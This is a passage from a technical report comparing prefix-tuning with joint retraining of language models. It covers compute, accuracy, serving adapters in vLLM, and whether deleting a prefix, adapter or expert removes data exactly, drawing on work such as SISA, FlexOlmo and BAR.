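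These totals leave out the search for good training settings. Sun and colleagues tried 16 combinations for each method and ran each combination from three random starts. With 48 runs per method, the new prefix would take 96 hours and the joint model 1,584. The ratio is the same, but two hours is an optimistic figure for prefix-tuning because the method is sensitive to its settings. Researchers are still working on that sensitivity. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) describes a trained gate that gradually introduces the prefix's influence to make training more stable.

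### Replacing the base model

Replacing the base model makes all eleven prefixes obsolete. A prefix's keys work only if the model's queries match them, and a new model has different weight matrices, so it produces different queries. Retraining the prefixes takes 22 hours, only a third less than joint retraining, and the operator must have kept the training data for every task.

A store of documents requires more compute. Training a good cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight processors, or four processor-hours. A hundred cartridges would need about 400 processor-hours every time the operator changed the base model.

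Several researchers have tried to carry trained prompts over to a new model instead. Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, did this for soft prompts, using the words that both models know. Each model has its own embedding for every word. If $V_s$ holds the old model's embeddings for some 4,000 tokens and $V_t$ the new model's, one can fit a function *f* that turns the first set into the second, and then apply it to the old prompt $P_s$:

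$$
f(V_s)\approx V_t,\qquad P'_t=f(P_s)
$$

This requires no task data and no training of the new model, but it assumes that soft prompts behave like word embeddings, which is not obvious. The new models were either versions of T5 Base trained from different random initializations or T5 models of a different size. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

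| New model and test | Prompt trained for it | Prompt carried over | Random prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, film-review sentences (SST2) | 92.3 | 64.7 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| Base, full film reviews (IMDB) | 94.2 | 67.1 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Large, film-review sentences (SST2) | 95.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Large, full film reviews (IMDB) | 96.1 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 77.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 88.9 per cent, but this is for the best settings and counts any improvement over the new model without a prompt as a success. On the larger model, the carried-over prompts did slightly worse on average than random numbers. The test was also easy, because the model only had to rank the possible labels. When it had to write the answer itself, carried-over prompts scored zero. Prompts from later in training carried over less reliably, apparently because they had adapted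 to features specific to one model.

*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports that soft prompts for retrieving facts transfer "extremely poorly" between models. The exception was a small model whose embeddings probably started as a copy of the larger model's. Replacing each trained vector with the nearest real word makes the prompt usable by any model, but it cut accuracy on the original model from 48.3 to 1.2 per cent.

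*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A soft prompt for a model that handles images and text kept part of its benefit when moved to another version of the model. On a measure of how well a model finds objects in pictures, it scored 4.0 points lower than on the 8-billion-parameter original. Moving the raw vectors also worked better than moving a written description of the prompt on 18 of 20 datasets. How much of the benefit carries over probably depends on how closely the two models are related.

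All of this evidence concerns soft prompts. A prefix is harder to transfer to a new model because it has trained keys and values at every layer, and the new model may have a different number of layers or keys of a different length. Word embeddings exist only at the input, so they don't provide a ready-made way to translate the keys and values in the layers above.

The old module may still be useful as a starting point. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that starting from a prompt trained for another model speeds up training considerably. This would reduce the 22 hours, though a trial on the models in question is needed before relying on the saving.

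### Storage

Li and Liang's thousandfold saving in storage is relative to keeping a fine-tuned copy of the model for each task. Prefixes save no storage compared with multi-task retraining, which also produces only one model. At two bytes per number, GPT-2 Medium takes up 690 megabytes either way, and eleven five-position prefixes add about 5.4 megabytes. Both methods also require keeping the training data for later retraining, and the data may well take up more space than the prefixes.

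### Accuracy

The usual evidence that prefixes match fine-tuning comes from Li and Liang (2021), who compared a prefix with a model fine-tuned on the same single task, not with a model trained on many tasks. The first four rows below are for GPT-2 Medium with a prefix 0.1 per cent of the model's size, and the last two are for BART.

| Test | Measure | Fine-tuning | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E) | BLEU | 68.2 | 69.7 |
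| WebNLG, topics seen in training | BLEU | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| WebNLG, new topics | BLEU | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| DART | BLEU | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| News summaries (XSUM), prefix of 2% | ROUGE-L | 37.25 | 36.05 |
| News summaries (XSUM), prefix of 0.1% | ROUGE-L | 37.25 | 35.05 |

The two methods perform about equally well at describing tables, except on the new topics in WebNLG, where the prefix is far ahead. Part of that lead seems specific to the smaller model, since it shrank with GPT-2 Large, where the prefix scored 47.7 and the other method 43.1. Prefixes also did better at summarising sports articles after training on other news. Li and Liang suspect that keeping the weights frozen helps a model with unfamiliar topics, but they call the reason an open question.

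On XSUM, which asks for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, fine-tuning scored higher than prefix-tuning. A prefix twenty times larger closed less than half of the gap in ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference. Li and Liang point out that XSUM has about four times as many examples as the table datasets and inputs 17 times as long, and that summarising may be harder. Input length could matter because a prefix's share of attention shrinks as the input grows.

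With 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes beat fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU points, and the lead narrowed as the amount of data grew.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in semantic parsing, but prefixes fell much further behind fine-tuning when data was plentiful. With only 87 to 219 examples, plain prefixes reached 57.1 per cent accuracy and fine-tuning 53.0. With around 20,000 examples per domain, fine-tuning reached 85.2 per cent and plain prefixes only 67 to 69. The output contains invented labels such as "IN:GET_LOCATION", which BART splits into long strings of fragments that it had probably never seen together. Sun and colleagues added each label to the vocabulary as a single token and trained its embedding along with the prefix, which raised accuracy to about 82.5 per cent. Even for the domain with the most labels, this added only 51 × 1,024 = 52,224 parameters to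 the module.

The advantage prefixes had with little data did not appear in the PrefixMemory-Tuning experiments on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, where prefixes performed worst of the methods compared. Neither those experiments nor the comparison of cartridges with LoRA adapters tests separate prefixes against one model retrained on all the tasks, the two options the operator must choose between.

### What tasks lose by training alone

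Training on several tasks together can improve each of them, because what the model learns from one task can help with another. Training each task separately loses this benefit. Pouramini and Faili's results for T5-base offer a way to estimate the loss. Their soft prompts combine a private part with parts that all tasks share. The table gives percentages for ordinary separate prompts and for their weighted-sum version, using 32 training examples per task.

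| Task | Separate prompts | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 52.2 | 90.4 |
| Does one sentence entail another, contradict it or neither? (MNLI) | 45.3 | 78.1 |
| Does one text entail another? (RTE) | 48.7 | 65.4 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST2) | 93.1 | 88.4 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 70.2 | 81.0 |

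The three tasks that gained most all concern how two pieces of text relate, so each can benefit a lot from training on the others. When trained alone, the prompts for the two yes-or-no tasks among them did no better than chance. But sharing can evidently hurt a task that does well by itself. Sentiment lost nearly five points, and in a second group of tasks, accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.4 to 79.7 per cent.

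With 5,000 examples per task, the shared version averaged 86.0 per cent, only five points more than with 32. So training prefixes separately is likely to lose the most accuracy when a new task has few examples and the store already holds prefixes for similar tasks. These figures come from sharing parts of soft prompts, not from retraining the model, which might produce more transfer between tasks or more interference.

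An operator can recover some of the loss without joint training. Su and colleagues found that a soft prompt trained on one task can work on a similar task without further training, and that starting from another task's prompt speeds up training and improves the result. To keep one private task's data out of another's prefix, the operator could start each private task's prefix from one trained on public data. This would probably help most when the public task resembles the private ones.

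### BAR: separate training against full retraining

The most direct comparison of separate training with retraining on a fairly recent language model uses much larger modules than prefixes. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, started from a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model based on Olmo 2 and added mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. They call the method BAR, for Branch-Adapt-Route:

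1. For each domain, give every layer of the model a second feed-forward network, called an expert. The original network stays frozen as the "anchor".
2. Train the expert for that domain separately. Mathematics and programming went through further pretraining on specialised text (mid-training), then example answers, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Tool use and safety needed only the example answers.
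3. Put the anchor and the four experts into one model. Where training has changed parts that the experts share, such as attention, average the different versions.
4. Freeze everything else and train a small router in each layer, using 5 per cent of the example answers.

The overall score averages seven categories of test. The table leaves out knowledge and reasoning, which changed little.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Programming | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
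|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Further training of the same model | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Joint retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Joint retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

BAR scores higher than the first kind of retraining, but the comparison is unfair because BAR's experts for mathematics and programming had mid-training. The last row gives a better comparison. BAR is 1.4 points behind there, mostly because of programming, even though it has five feed-forward networks per layer and the retrained model has one. However, BAR takes less compute to change.

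Adding a domain with BAR requires training one expert and a new router, so each addition takes about the same compute however many domains there are. Joint retraining processes every domain again, so each addition takes more compute than the last and the total grows quadratically, as in the eleven-task example. BAR can also upgrade one expert without retraining the others. A better programming expert raised the programming score from 33.4 to 49.9, while scores in the other categories changed by less than two points.

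Scores on existing tasks did change, though, with chat falling by ten points between the starting model and the finished one. BAR averages the shared parts and retrains the router after every change, so it cannot guarantee that existing tasks stay exactly as they were. Prefixes do provide that guarantee when the other prefixes and the frozen model are left untouched.

Morrison and colleagues also found that freezing all the shared parts worked badly. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3, against 46.4 when training could also change the embeddings and the output matrix, because tool use involves new tokens. Sun and colleagues had the same difficulty with their labels. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the shared layers were unfrozen too. Prefixes act through attention, unlike BAR's experts, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason not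 to expect a completely frozen model to learn everything that retraining can teach.

Each BAR expert has billions of parameters, compared with a quarter of a million in a five-position prefix for GPT-2 Medium. The BAR model also takes more compute to run with each added domain. Its overall score was 48.2 with four of the five experts active, but dropped to 36.8 with three. BAR also shares the prefix's main weakness, since a new anchor model requires retraining all the experts.

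### Serving

A jointly trained model needs no extra parts to run a query, whereas a prefix takes up positions in the context that every new token must attend to in every layer. Li and Liang found that longer prefixes had a negligible effect on speed, because a graphics processor handles all the positions in parallel. In their summarising task, they put a prefix of 200 positions in front of articles of up to 512 tokens.

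When one batch mixes many users, all their prefixes have to be loaded into memory. A thousand five-position prefixes for GPT-2 Medium take about half a gigabyte. A thousand large cartridges would not fit on any single processor, so the system would have to fetch them as queries arrive.

The software is a bigger obstacle. vLLM, an open-source server for language models, supports LoRA adapters well. According to its *LoRA Adapters* guide, a client requests an adapter by name, as if it were a separate model, and the server can process that request in parallel with requests for the base model and other adapters. KServe is a deployment system that uses vLLM. Its documentation page *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* gives an adapter-switching overhead of about 1 to 5 milliseconds per request, and typical sizes of 50 to 500 megabytes for an adapter and 10 to 100 gigabytes for a full model.

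The operator can also load, replace and unload adapters while the server is running. vLLM warns that this feature carries security risks and should be used only in an isolated, fully trusted environment. An optional plugin looks up any adapter that a request names and loads it from a folder or an online store. If that plugin is on and the file is still there, unloading an adapter may not keep it disabled, because the next request that names it can load it again.

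Trained prompts have less support than LoRA in vLLM. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists an option for loading "prompt adapters", but the vLLM project has since removed the feature. The *Feature Support* page for vLLM Ascend, a plugin that runs vLLM on Huawei's processors, marks it as deprecated, with no plan to support it. vLLM's current feature list includes LoRA but not trained prefixes. The list's "prefix caching" entry refers to a different feature, which reuses the cache of text that several requests share.

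vLLM may still accept a soft prompt as embeddings, since users in the vLLM forum thread *Prompt_embeds usage in vllm openai completion api* discuss a setting that lets a request supply embeddings instead of text. This setting doesn't help with a full prefix, which adds keys and values at every layer. To serve prefixes with vLLM, an operator would therefore have to write and maintain code that puts them in the cache, whereas LoRA adapters work without modifying vLLM. Other servers may differ, but for a small team this work could easily outweigh the hours saved in training.

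## What deleting a prefix is guaranteed to remove

In the eleven-task example, removing a task took 30 hours of joint retraining, while an operator with separate prefixes only had to delete a file. The comparison is fair only if both methods leave a system that the removed data never influenced. Retraining on the other ten tasks does this if it starts from a base model that never saw the data. Deleting a prefix can do it too, but an operator can easily let the data influence other parts of the system without noticing.

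### A definition of exact removal

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define removal by comparing two histories. In one, an operator trains on a dataset *D* together with some extra data *d*, and later removes *d*. In the other, the operator trains on *D* alone. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, so each history leads to a probability distribution over possible models. Removal is exact if the two distributions are identical. With *T* for the training procedure and *U* for the removal procedure, the condition is

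$$
U\big(T(D\cup d),\,d\big)\ \overset{\text{dist.}}{=}\ T(D)
$$

Inspecting the weights cannot confirm what deleting a prefix removed, because two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and runs on different data can produce the same weights. The evidence has to be the procedure, so the operator must be able to document it.

For exact removal, Bourtoule and colleagues require a removed record to have no influence on the model. This is stricter than differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a trained model. That limit must be above zero for the model to learn anything from its data.

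### Why deleting an isolated prefix is exact

Let $\phi$ be the frozen weights and $D_1,\dots,D_n$ the datasets. The operator trains each prefix separately with a procedure *A* and random choices $r_j$, so that $P_j=A(\phi,D_j,r_j)$. Callers select a prefix by name, so there is no learned router. After the operator deletes $P_i$, the system consists of

$$
\phi\quad\text{and}\quad A(\phi,D_j,r_j)\ \text{ for every } j\neq i
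$$

An operator who never had $D_i$ would hold the same list, with random choices drawn in the same way. The two systems therefore have the same distribution, and with the same random seeds they would be identical apart from rounding.

The random choices may be shared between prefixes, as long as they don't depend on the data. The argument relies on four premises:

1. The base model never saw $D_i$.
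2. The operator did not train any other prefix with $P_i$ loaded, or start one from a copy of it.
3. No shared network, router or tuning choice used $D_i$.
4. No copy of the prefix or its data survives, including in caches, logs and models trained on the system's output.

To remove a single record from $D_i$ exactly, the operator must return to the original starting point and train a new prefix on the remaining records. Continuing to train the old prefix without that record would not be exact, because the old prefix already depends on it.

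### Sharded retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues use the same argument for whole models. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into shards, and train a separate model on each.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice.
3. To answer a query, run all the models and take a majority vote.
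4. To remove a record, find its shard, go back to the last checkpoint from before its slice, and retrain from there without the record.

With *S* shards and *R* slices, removing one record can be up to $(R+1)S/2$ times as fast as retraining everything, or 510 times as fast with 20 shards and 50 slices. Measured savings were far smaller because several requests affect many shards. On average, eight random requests fall into nearly seven of 20 shards, and 39 requests fall into about 17. With eight requests on a dataset of purchases, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two points of accuracy. With 39 requests on ImageNet, a large image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast. It also lost 19 points of accuracy there, because each model had too little data for a difficult task.

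Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about two points. But the guarantee then depends on the premise about the base model, which SISA doesn't need when it starts every model from random weights.

In a store of prefixes, the tasks or users form natural shards. If each user has a private prefix, removing a user requires no retraining. If a thousand users share one prefix, removing any of them means retraining that prefix, and training took two hours in the eleven-task example. Splitting the data over 20 prefixes would cut the retraining time to about six minutes, but every query would then need 20 passes. A service can keep using the other shards' prompts while one is retrained, as Bowman and colleagues propose for their image prompts.

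*Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) adapted SISA to language tasks with parameter-efficient modules. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained one LoRA adapter for each group of documents with the same access rights. Withholding a group's adapter from Llama 2 raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 2.4 to 15.2 on that group's documents. The adapters all start from the same random seed, which Fleshman and colleagues consider necessary for mixing them. The shared seed doesn't affect the proof, because it contains nothing from the data.

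### When the base model has seen the data

Suppose a publisher withdraws a set of news articles, and the operator deletes the prefix trained on them. If the base model was also pretrained on those articles, its frozen weights still depend on them. Deleting the prefix undoes only the prefix's training, so the deletion is not exact with respect to the articles.

Papers on exact removal with adapters usually assume that this problem does not arise. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) explicitly limits deletion requests to the private data used for fine-tuning. This assumption is reasonable for hospital records that never left the hospital, but hard to defend for anything that was once on the public web.

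### Prefixes built on older prefixes

If training of the prefix for discharge letters started from a copy of the prefix for patient records, the older prefix still influences the newer one after it is deleted. To remove that influence, the operator would have to keep a record of which prefix each one was copied from, and retrain every descendant of a deleted prefix from a clean starting point.

S³T, a method from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, makes these dependencies explicit. It trains LoRA adapters one layer at a time on slices of data. The adapter in the model's top layer learns from slice 1. With that adapter frozen, the one in the next layer down learns from slices 1 and 2, and so on. If somebody withdraws data from slice 3 of five, the adapters for slices 3, 4 and 5 must be deleted, but those for slices 1 and 2 can stay. If the data came from slice 1, all five must be deleted.

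The order of the slices therefore matters. In one of their examples, the next deletion falls in one of three slices, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the operator trains on them in that order, an average of 0.6 slices (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1) remain usable after the deletion. In the reverse order, the average is 1.4. The same applies to a chain of prefixes, so data that people are likely to withdraw should come last or, better still, be kept outside the chain.

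S³T also trains several copies of the model on different orders of the slices and switches to the copy that loses the least. Turning off an adapter in this way only disables it, so the operator still has to delete it.

### Shared networks and tuning choices

In *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, Clive, Cao and Rei (2021) combined a general prefix for a task with a smaller "control prefix" for each kind of input. To summarise BBC articles, for example, they trained control prefixes for sections of the website such as Formula 1 and science. The system loads the general prefix for every article and adds the control prefix for its section.

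The saved control prefixes look like independent files, but their training was not isolated. If *g* is the helper network used in training and $c_s$ the short vectors for section *s*, the saved control prefix is

$$
C_s=g(c_s)
$$

The same *g* also produces every other section's control prefix and the general prefix. (There are three such networks, one for each kind of attention in the model, and all the prefixes share them.) A training step on a Formula 1 article changes *g*, which also changes the keys and values of the science prefix. The general prefix is also trained directly on the Formula 1 articles. Both effects remain after the operator deletes the Formula 1 prefix and discards *g*.

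Clive and colleagues found that giving the control prefixes separate networks made training unstable and hurt performance, though they were not trying to make data removable. This suggests that performance and removability conflict for prefixes that work together on the same query, though not for prefixes that the operator trains and loads one at a time. The premise still holds when each prefix has its own helper network, as in Li and Liang's method, and when a cartridge is initialised from public text.

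A removed task can also influence the remaining prefixes through the choice of tuning settings. If an operator tries 16 combinations of settings on all the tasks and keeps the one with the best average, the removed task may have affected which one was kept. Every remaining prefix then depends on the removed data, so removal isn't exact. The practical harm is small, since a choice among 16 options can convey at most four bits of information about all the datasets together. Choosing the settings on public data avoids the problem.

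### What a router remembers

Laguna and colleagues' nearest-neighbour router for cartridges stores embeddings of questions that the model generated from the document. Suppose the operator deletes a patient's cartridge but leaves its router running. Somebody then asks whether the patient takes a certain drug, and the question's embedding is very close to the stored ones. Anyone who can see the similarity score, or whether the router accepted the question, gets a hint about what was in the file. Each cartridge has its own router, so deleting the two together solves this.

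The retriever in *AdapterSwap* is harder to split into per-group parts. It embeds sample documents from every group, uses linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate the groups, and then fits a statistical model with one cluster per adapter. The directions depend on all the groups. Suppose three groups of equal spread are centred at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 5), and the method keeps only one direction. That direction is almost vertical, because the third group is so far away. Without the third group, it would be horizontal, which is the direction that separates the other two. Unless the operator refits the retriever after deleting a group, it would therefore still use directions that were partly determined by that group's documents.

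Fleshman and colleagues write that after a removal only the affected adapter needs retraining, but exact removal also requires refitting the retriever without the deleted group's samples. They say this step takes little computation when an adapter is added, so it should not be an obstacle. The alternative they tested, which does not use the group labels, also depends on every group and was much less accurate. With Llama 2, it picked the right adapter 53 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the method that uses the labels.

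SISA avoids the problem by combining its models' predictions with a vote that uses no training data. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered a trained controller that gives more weight to the better models for each query. It improved accuracy modestly, but they judged the gain not worth retraining the controller after deletions.

### Data owners who withdraw from FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built the exact-removal argument into a much larger system. Several organisations want to contribute to one language model without sharing their data and with the right to withdraw later. They begin with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each owner then does the following:

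1. Copy the feed-forward network in every layer of the public model. The copy becomes the owner's expert, and the original stays frozen beside it.
2. Give the expert a routing vector, which starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents.
3. Train the expert and its routing vector on the owner's data. Attention and all other public parts stay frozen.

Shi and colleagues assemble the final model by putting the experts side by side and stacking their routing vectors into a matrix. In each layer, the router compares a token's vector with every row and activates the experts with the highest scores. When an owner withdraws, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its row. Nothing else in the model depended on that owner's data, so the proof for isolated prefixes also applies here.

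Training each expert alongside the frozen public network helps the experts work together, even though they are never trained with each other. In a test with four experts, counting the public one, average performance was 46.7 when the experts were trained this way and 38.8 when each was trained without the public network. This is encouraging for the proposal to train private cartridges alongside frozen public ones, although experts and cartridges work differently. BAR, the method for separately trained domains, loses the deletion guarantee because it averages the shared layers and trains its router on examples from every domain.

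*FlexOlmo* also has an optional step that breaks the third premise. The owner trains a classifier to recognise public documents that resemble the private data, and the operator uses these look-alikes to tune all the routing vectors together. The tuning uses only public documents, but the private data determined which ones. If the news owner withdraws after this step, the vectors for mathematics and programming still reflect what the news collection looked like. The operator can make the removal exact again by going back to the untuned vectors and repeating the step without that owner's look-alikes. Leaving the step out lowers the average score of the full model with eight experts only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

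Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. The model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. Even exact removal of the news collection leaves most of the ability to write news. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing without that collection, and the full model scored 80.7.

Another of their tests shows what to expect from an audit after a deletion. They gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked whether any of ten attempts at a continuation nearly reproduced the original. The mathematics expert on its own did so for 1.6 per cent of the documents, and the combined model for 0.7 per cent. The public model, which was not trained on the collection, still did so for 0.1 per cent, apparently because some openings allow only one natural continuation. The same test should therefore turn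 up about ten documents even after an exact deletion, so an auditor who required zero would be asking for more than exact removal.

The 0.7 per cent also shows that a right to withdraw is limited, because deleting the expert cannot take back what somebody extracted while it was in use. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which limits what a user can extract.

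### Copies, logs and distilled models

The proof assumes that a deleted prefix is really gone. This depends on how the system is run, and it is often the hardest premise to meet. A cartridge's training set contains a copy of the document, because self-study pairs each generated conversation with the chunk of text it came from. Anyone who finds the training set can read the document or train the cartridge again.

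Methods designed for deletion create copies too. SISA saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice of data, and every checkpoint saved after training on the removed record's slice depends on that record. The operator has to destroy those checkpoints along with the final model.

A prefix's training data can reach other models through logged replies. Suppose a clinic answers questions with a prefix trained on patient records, keeps the replies, and later fine-tunes a smaller model on them. The smaller model has learned from the records indirectly, through the replies, and deleting the prefix doesn't change it. The clinic would have to retrain it without the affected replies, which requires knowing which prefix was loaded for each one. A log of prefix names is therefore worth keeping, even when the replies should be deleted.

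### One prompt per class, trained together

Hendrix, Carnemolla and colleagues (2025) claim more in *Pre-Forgettable Models* than their design supports. They wanted an image classifier that forgets a class as soon as the operator deletes that class's prompt, with no retraining. They froze a vision transformer, gave each class a soft prompt at the input, and added LoRA adapters and a classifier that all the classes share.

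Training has two goals. When an image comes with the right class prompt and some randomly chosen wrong ones, the model should name the class. When it comes with wrong prompts only, the model should give every class the same probability. If $S^+$ is a set of prompts that includes the right one, $S^-$ a set that doesn't, and *u* the uniform distribution over classes, training minimises

$$
\underbrace{\ell\big(f(x,S^+),\,y\big)}_{\text{name the class}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x,S^-)\,\big\|\,u\big)}_{\text{otherwise, have no opinion}}
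$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification error and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The table shows average accuracy in per cent after deleting one prompt. "Ordinary training" is the same system trained only to name the class, with every prompt in place.

| Images | Ordinary training | Remaining classes | Deleted class | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 8 classes | 98.6 | 97.6 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
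| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 86.0 | 85.1 | 18.8 | 14.3 |
| Organs in CT scans, 11 classes | 79.8 | 82.2 | 7.7 | 9.1 |

The prompts clearly work as switches. Hendrix and colleagues go further and describe the model after deletion as if it had never learned the class. By the definition of exact removal, this is false. The shared adapters and classifier trained on images of every class, and they stay when a prompt goes. The second training goal also adjusts the other prompts on images of the deleted class, since those prompts have to produce a flat answer for them. (The formal description in the paper calls the prompts the only trainable components, but the experiments train the adapters and classifier as well.)

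Training on one class of blood cell made this classifier give flat outputs for that class. A classifier not trained on the class wouldn't usually do this, and might well misclassify those cells as another kind with high confidence.

The privacy test does not settle whether deleting prompts removes what was learned from their training data, because a model can evidently pass it while retaining a great deal. After the operator deletes all the prompts but one, an attacker tries to use the model's confidence to tell which images were in the training set. The attack almost never succeeded, with rates between 0 and 0.12 per cent. But a model that has learned to spread its confidence evenly across classes gives the attacker little information. Another method in the same comparison was almost as resistant, at 0 to 0.32 per cent, although it still correctly classified 68 to 75 per cent of the images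 from "forgotten" classes.

In another test, Hendrix and colleagues kept the prompts and removed the LoRA adapters. Accuracy on blood cells fell to 11.7 per cent, compared with 75.7 for the system with ordinary training. They take this as protection against someone who steals the prompts. But it also means recognising a class depends heavily on the shared adapters, which remain after a deletion.

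A better test would be to train the whole system again without one class, then compare it with the system that had only lost that class's prompt. If a new prompt could restore the class from fewer examples in the system that had only lost the prompt, the shared parts must have retained something useful about the class. Giving each class its own prompt, adapter and classifier, trained only on that class's source, could also avoid the problem. Bowman and colleagues did this with prompts and classifiers for separate data sources, and dropped 20 of them one by one.

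### Narrower meanings of exactness

Recent papers also use the word "exact" for narrower guarantees. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that combines a small frozen "schema", which captures the overall structure of the data, with a table of sums that correct the schema's predictions. Removing a record usually means subtracting its contribution from the sums, although 0.5 per cent of removals in the paper's tests triggered a full rebuild. The method came within two points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets.

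The schema is a shared part trained on data, like the helper network in Control Prefixes. Tavory and colleagues promise to remove "the information named by a deletion request", and a separate version of their method removes every trace of an input but lowers accuracy further. Operators who advertise exact removal should therefore state what they remove.

Other modules suppress knowledge instead of adding it. *LUNE* (2025) trains a LoRA adapter on examples of unwanted knowledge so that a frozen model stops showing it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts an adapter that at first changes nothing and then learns to disturb the model's internal vectors for the material to be forgotten. Both leave the original weights unchanged, so the unwanted knowledge stays in the model. Unlike deleting a prefix, which removes what the prefix stored, deleting one of these adapters brings that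 knowledge back.

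## What the frozen model still knows after deletion

Deleting a prefix removes what the prefix stored, but the frozen model keeps any abilities it already had that the prefix only brought out. Such an ability may remain as a latent capability, one that the model's weights support but that the model does not show under ordinary prompting. Deleting a prefix to stop a model from doing something may therefore be less effective than the operator expects.

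### The argument from unchanged weights

The argument that deletion leaves latent capabilities behind goes as follows:

1. Training a prefix changes only the prefix, so the base weights $\phi$ stay as they were.
2. Deleting the prefix does not change $\phi$ either. The operator is left with exactly the model they started from.
3. If the prefix mainly steered, the knowledge and skills behind the behavior were in $\phi$ all along, and they are still there.
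4. Anyone who can train and load a prefix on this model, and who has similar data, can therefore rebuild the prefix for about its original price.

The claims about unchanged weights follow from the definition of a prefix. So does the claim about the compute needed to retrain one, because a new training run starts from the same $\phi$ whether or not an earlier prefix existed. Retraining can take less compute than the first attempt, since someone who knows which settings worked can skip the search for them.

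Loading trained vectors requires more access than a chat window gives. Customers who are allowed to upload modules can do it, and so can anyone who has downloaded the weights. Deleting a prefix lets the operator control what ordinary users get from the service, but not what people can do with their own copy of the model.

A prefix that works does not establish that it mainly steered capabilities already latent in the frozen model. Hsu and Lai proved that the right soft prompt can make even a random attention layer approximate a very wide range of functions. If a capability counted as latent whenever some prefix could produce it, a random network would have almost every capability.

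A more useful definition is that a capability is latent to the extent that a new prefix can restore it with less data, fewer positions or less training than a prefix would need to produce it in a similar model that never learned it. By this definition, the pretrained GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting* had latent knowledge of language, since prefixes trained on a copy with random weights did barely better than guessing.

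### A summarisation prefix and a cartridge of private records

Li and Liang trained a prefix for summarising BBC articles with BART. In 2021 BART did not follow a plain instruction to summarise, so deleting the prefix would have stopped ordinary users from getting summaries. The frozen weights would still have supported summarising, since even a very small prefix had come close to the performance of full fine-tuning. To rebuild the prefix, someone would have needed only news articles with summaries, which are easy to find.

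Deleting a summarisation prefix does not stop a model from summarising. With a current model, a user can simply ask for a summary. Deletion does remove the style that the prefix had learned, but a few examples in the prompt may bring much of it back.

A cartridge trained on private medical records is different. A definition from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, makes the difference precise. They study unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. In their definition, the weights contain no information about a question if a different answer would not have made the weights predictably different. Suppose that *Y* is a patient's dosage, either 20 or 40 milligrams. If nobody used the record in pretraining, $\phi$ would have been the same either way:

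$$
I(\phi;Y)=0
$$

where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Deleting the cartridge leaves $\phi$ as it was, so the mutual information remains zero. Rebuilding the cartridge requires the record, and someone who has the record can already read the dosage in it.

Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, but many questions about patients can sometimes be guessed. On LongHealth, Qwen3 8B answered 37.5 per cent of the questions correctly without any record or cartridge, while random guessing would get about 20 per cent. The model was presumably using general medical knowledge to rule out unlikely answers. An auditor should compare the score after a deletion with the base model's score rather than the score expected from random guessing, as with the extraction test in *FlexOlmo*.

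### Prefixes that suppress knowledge

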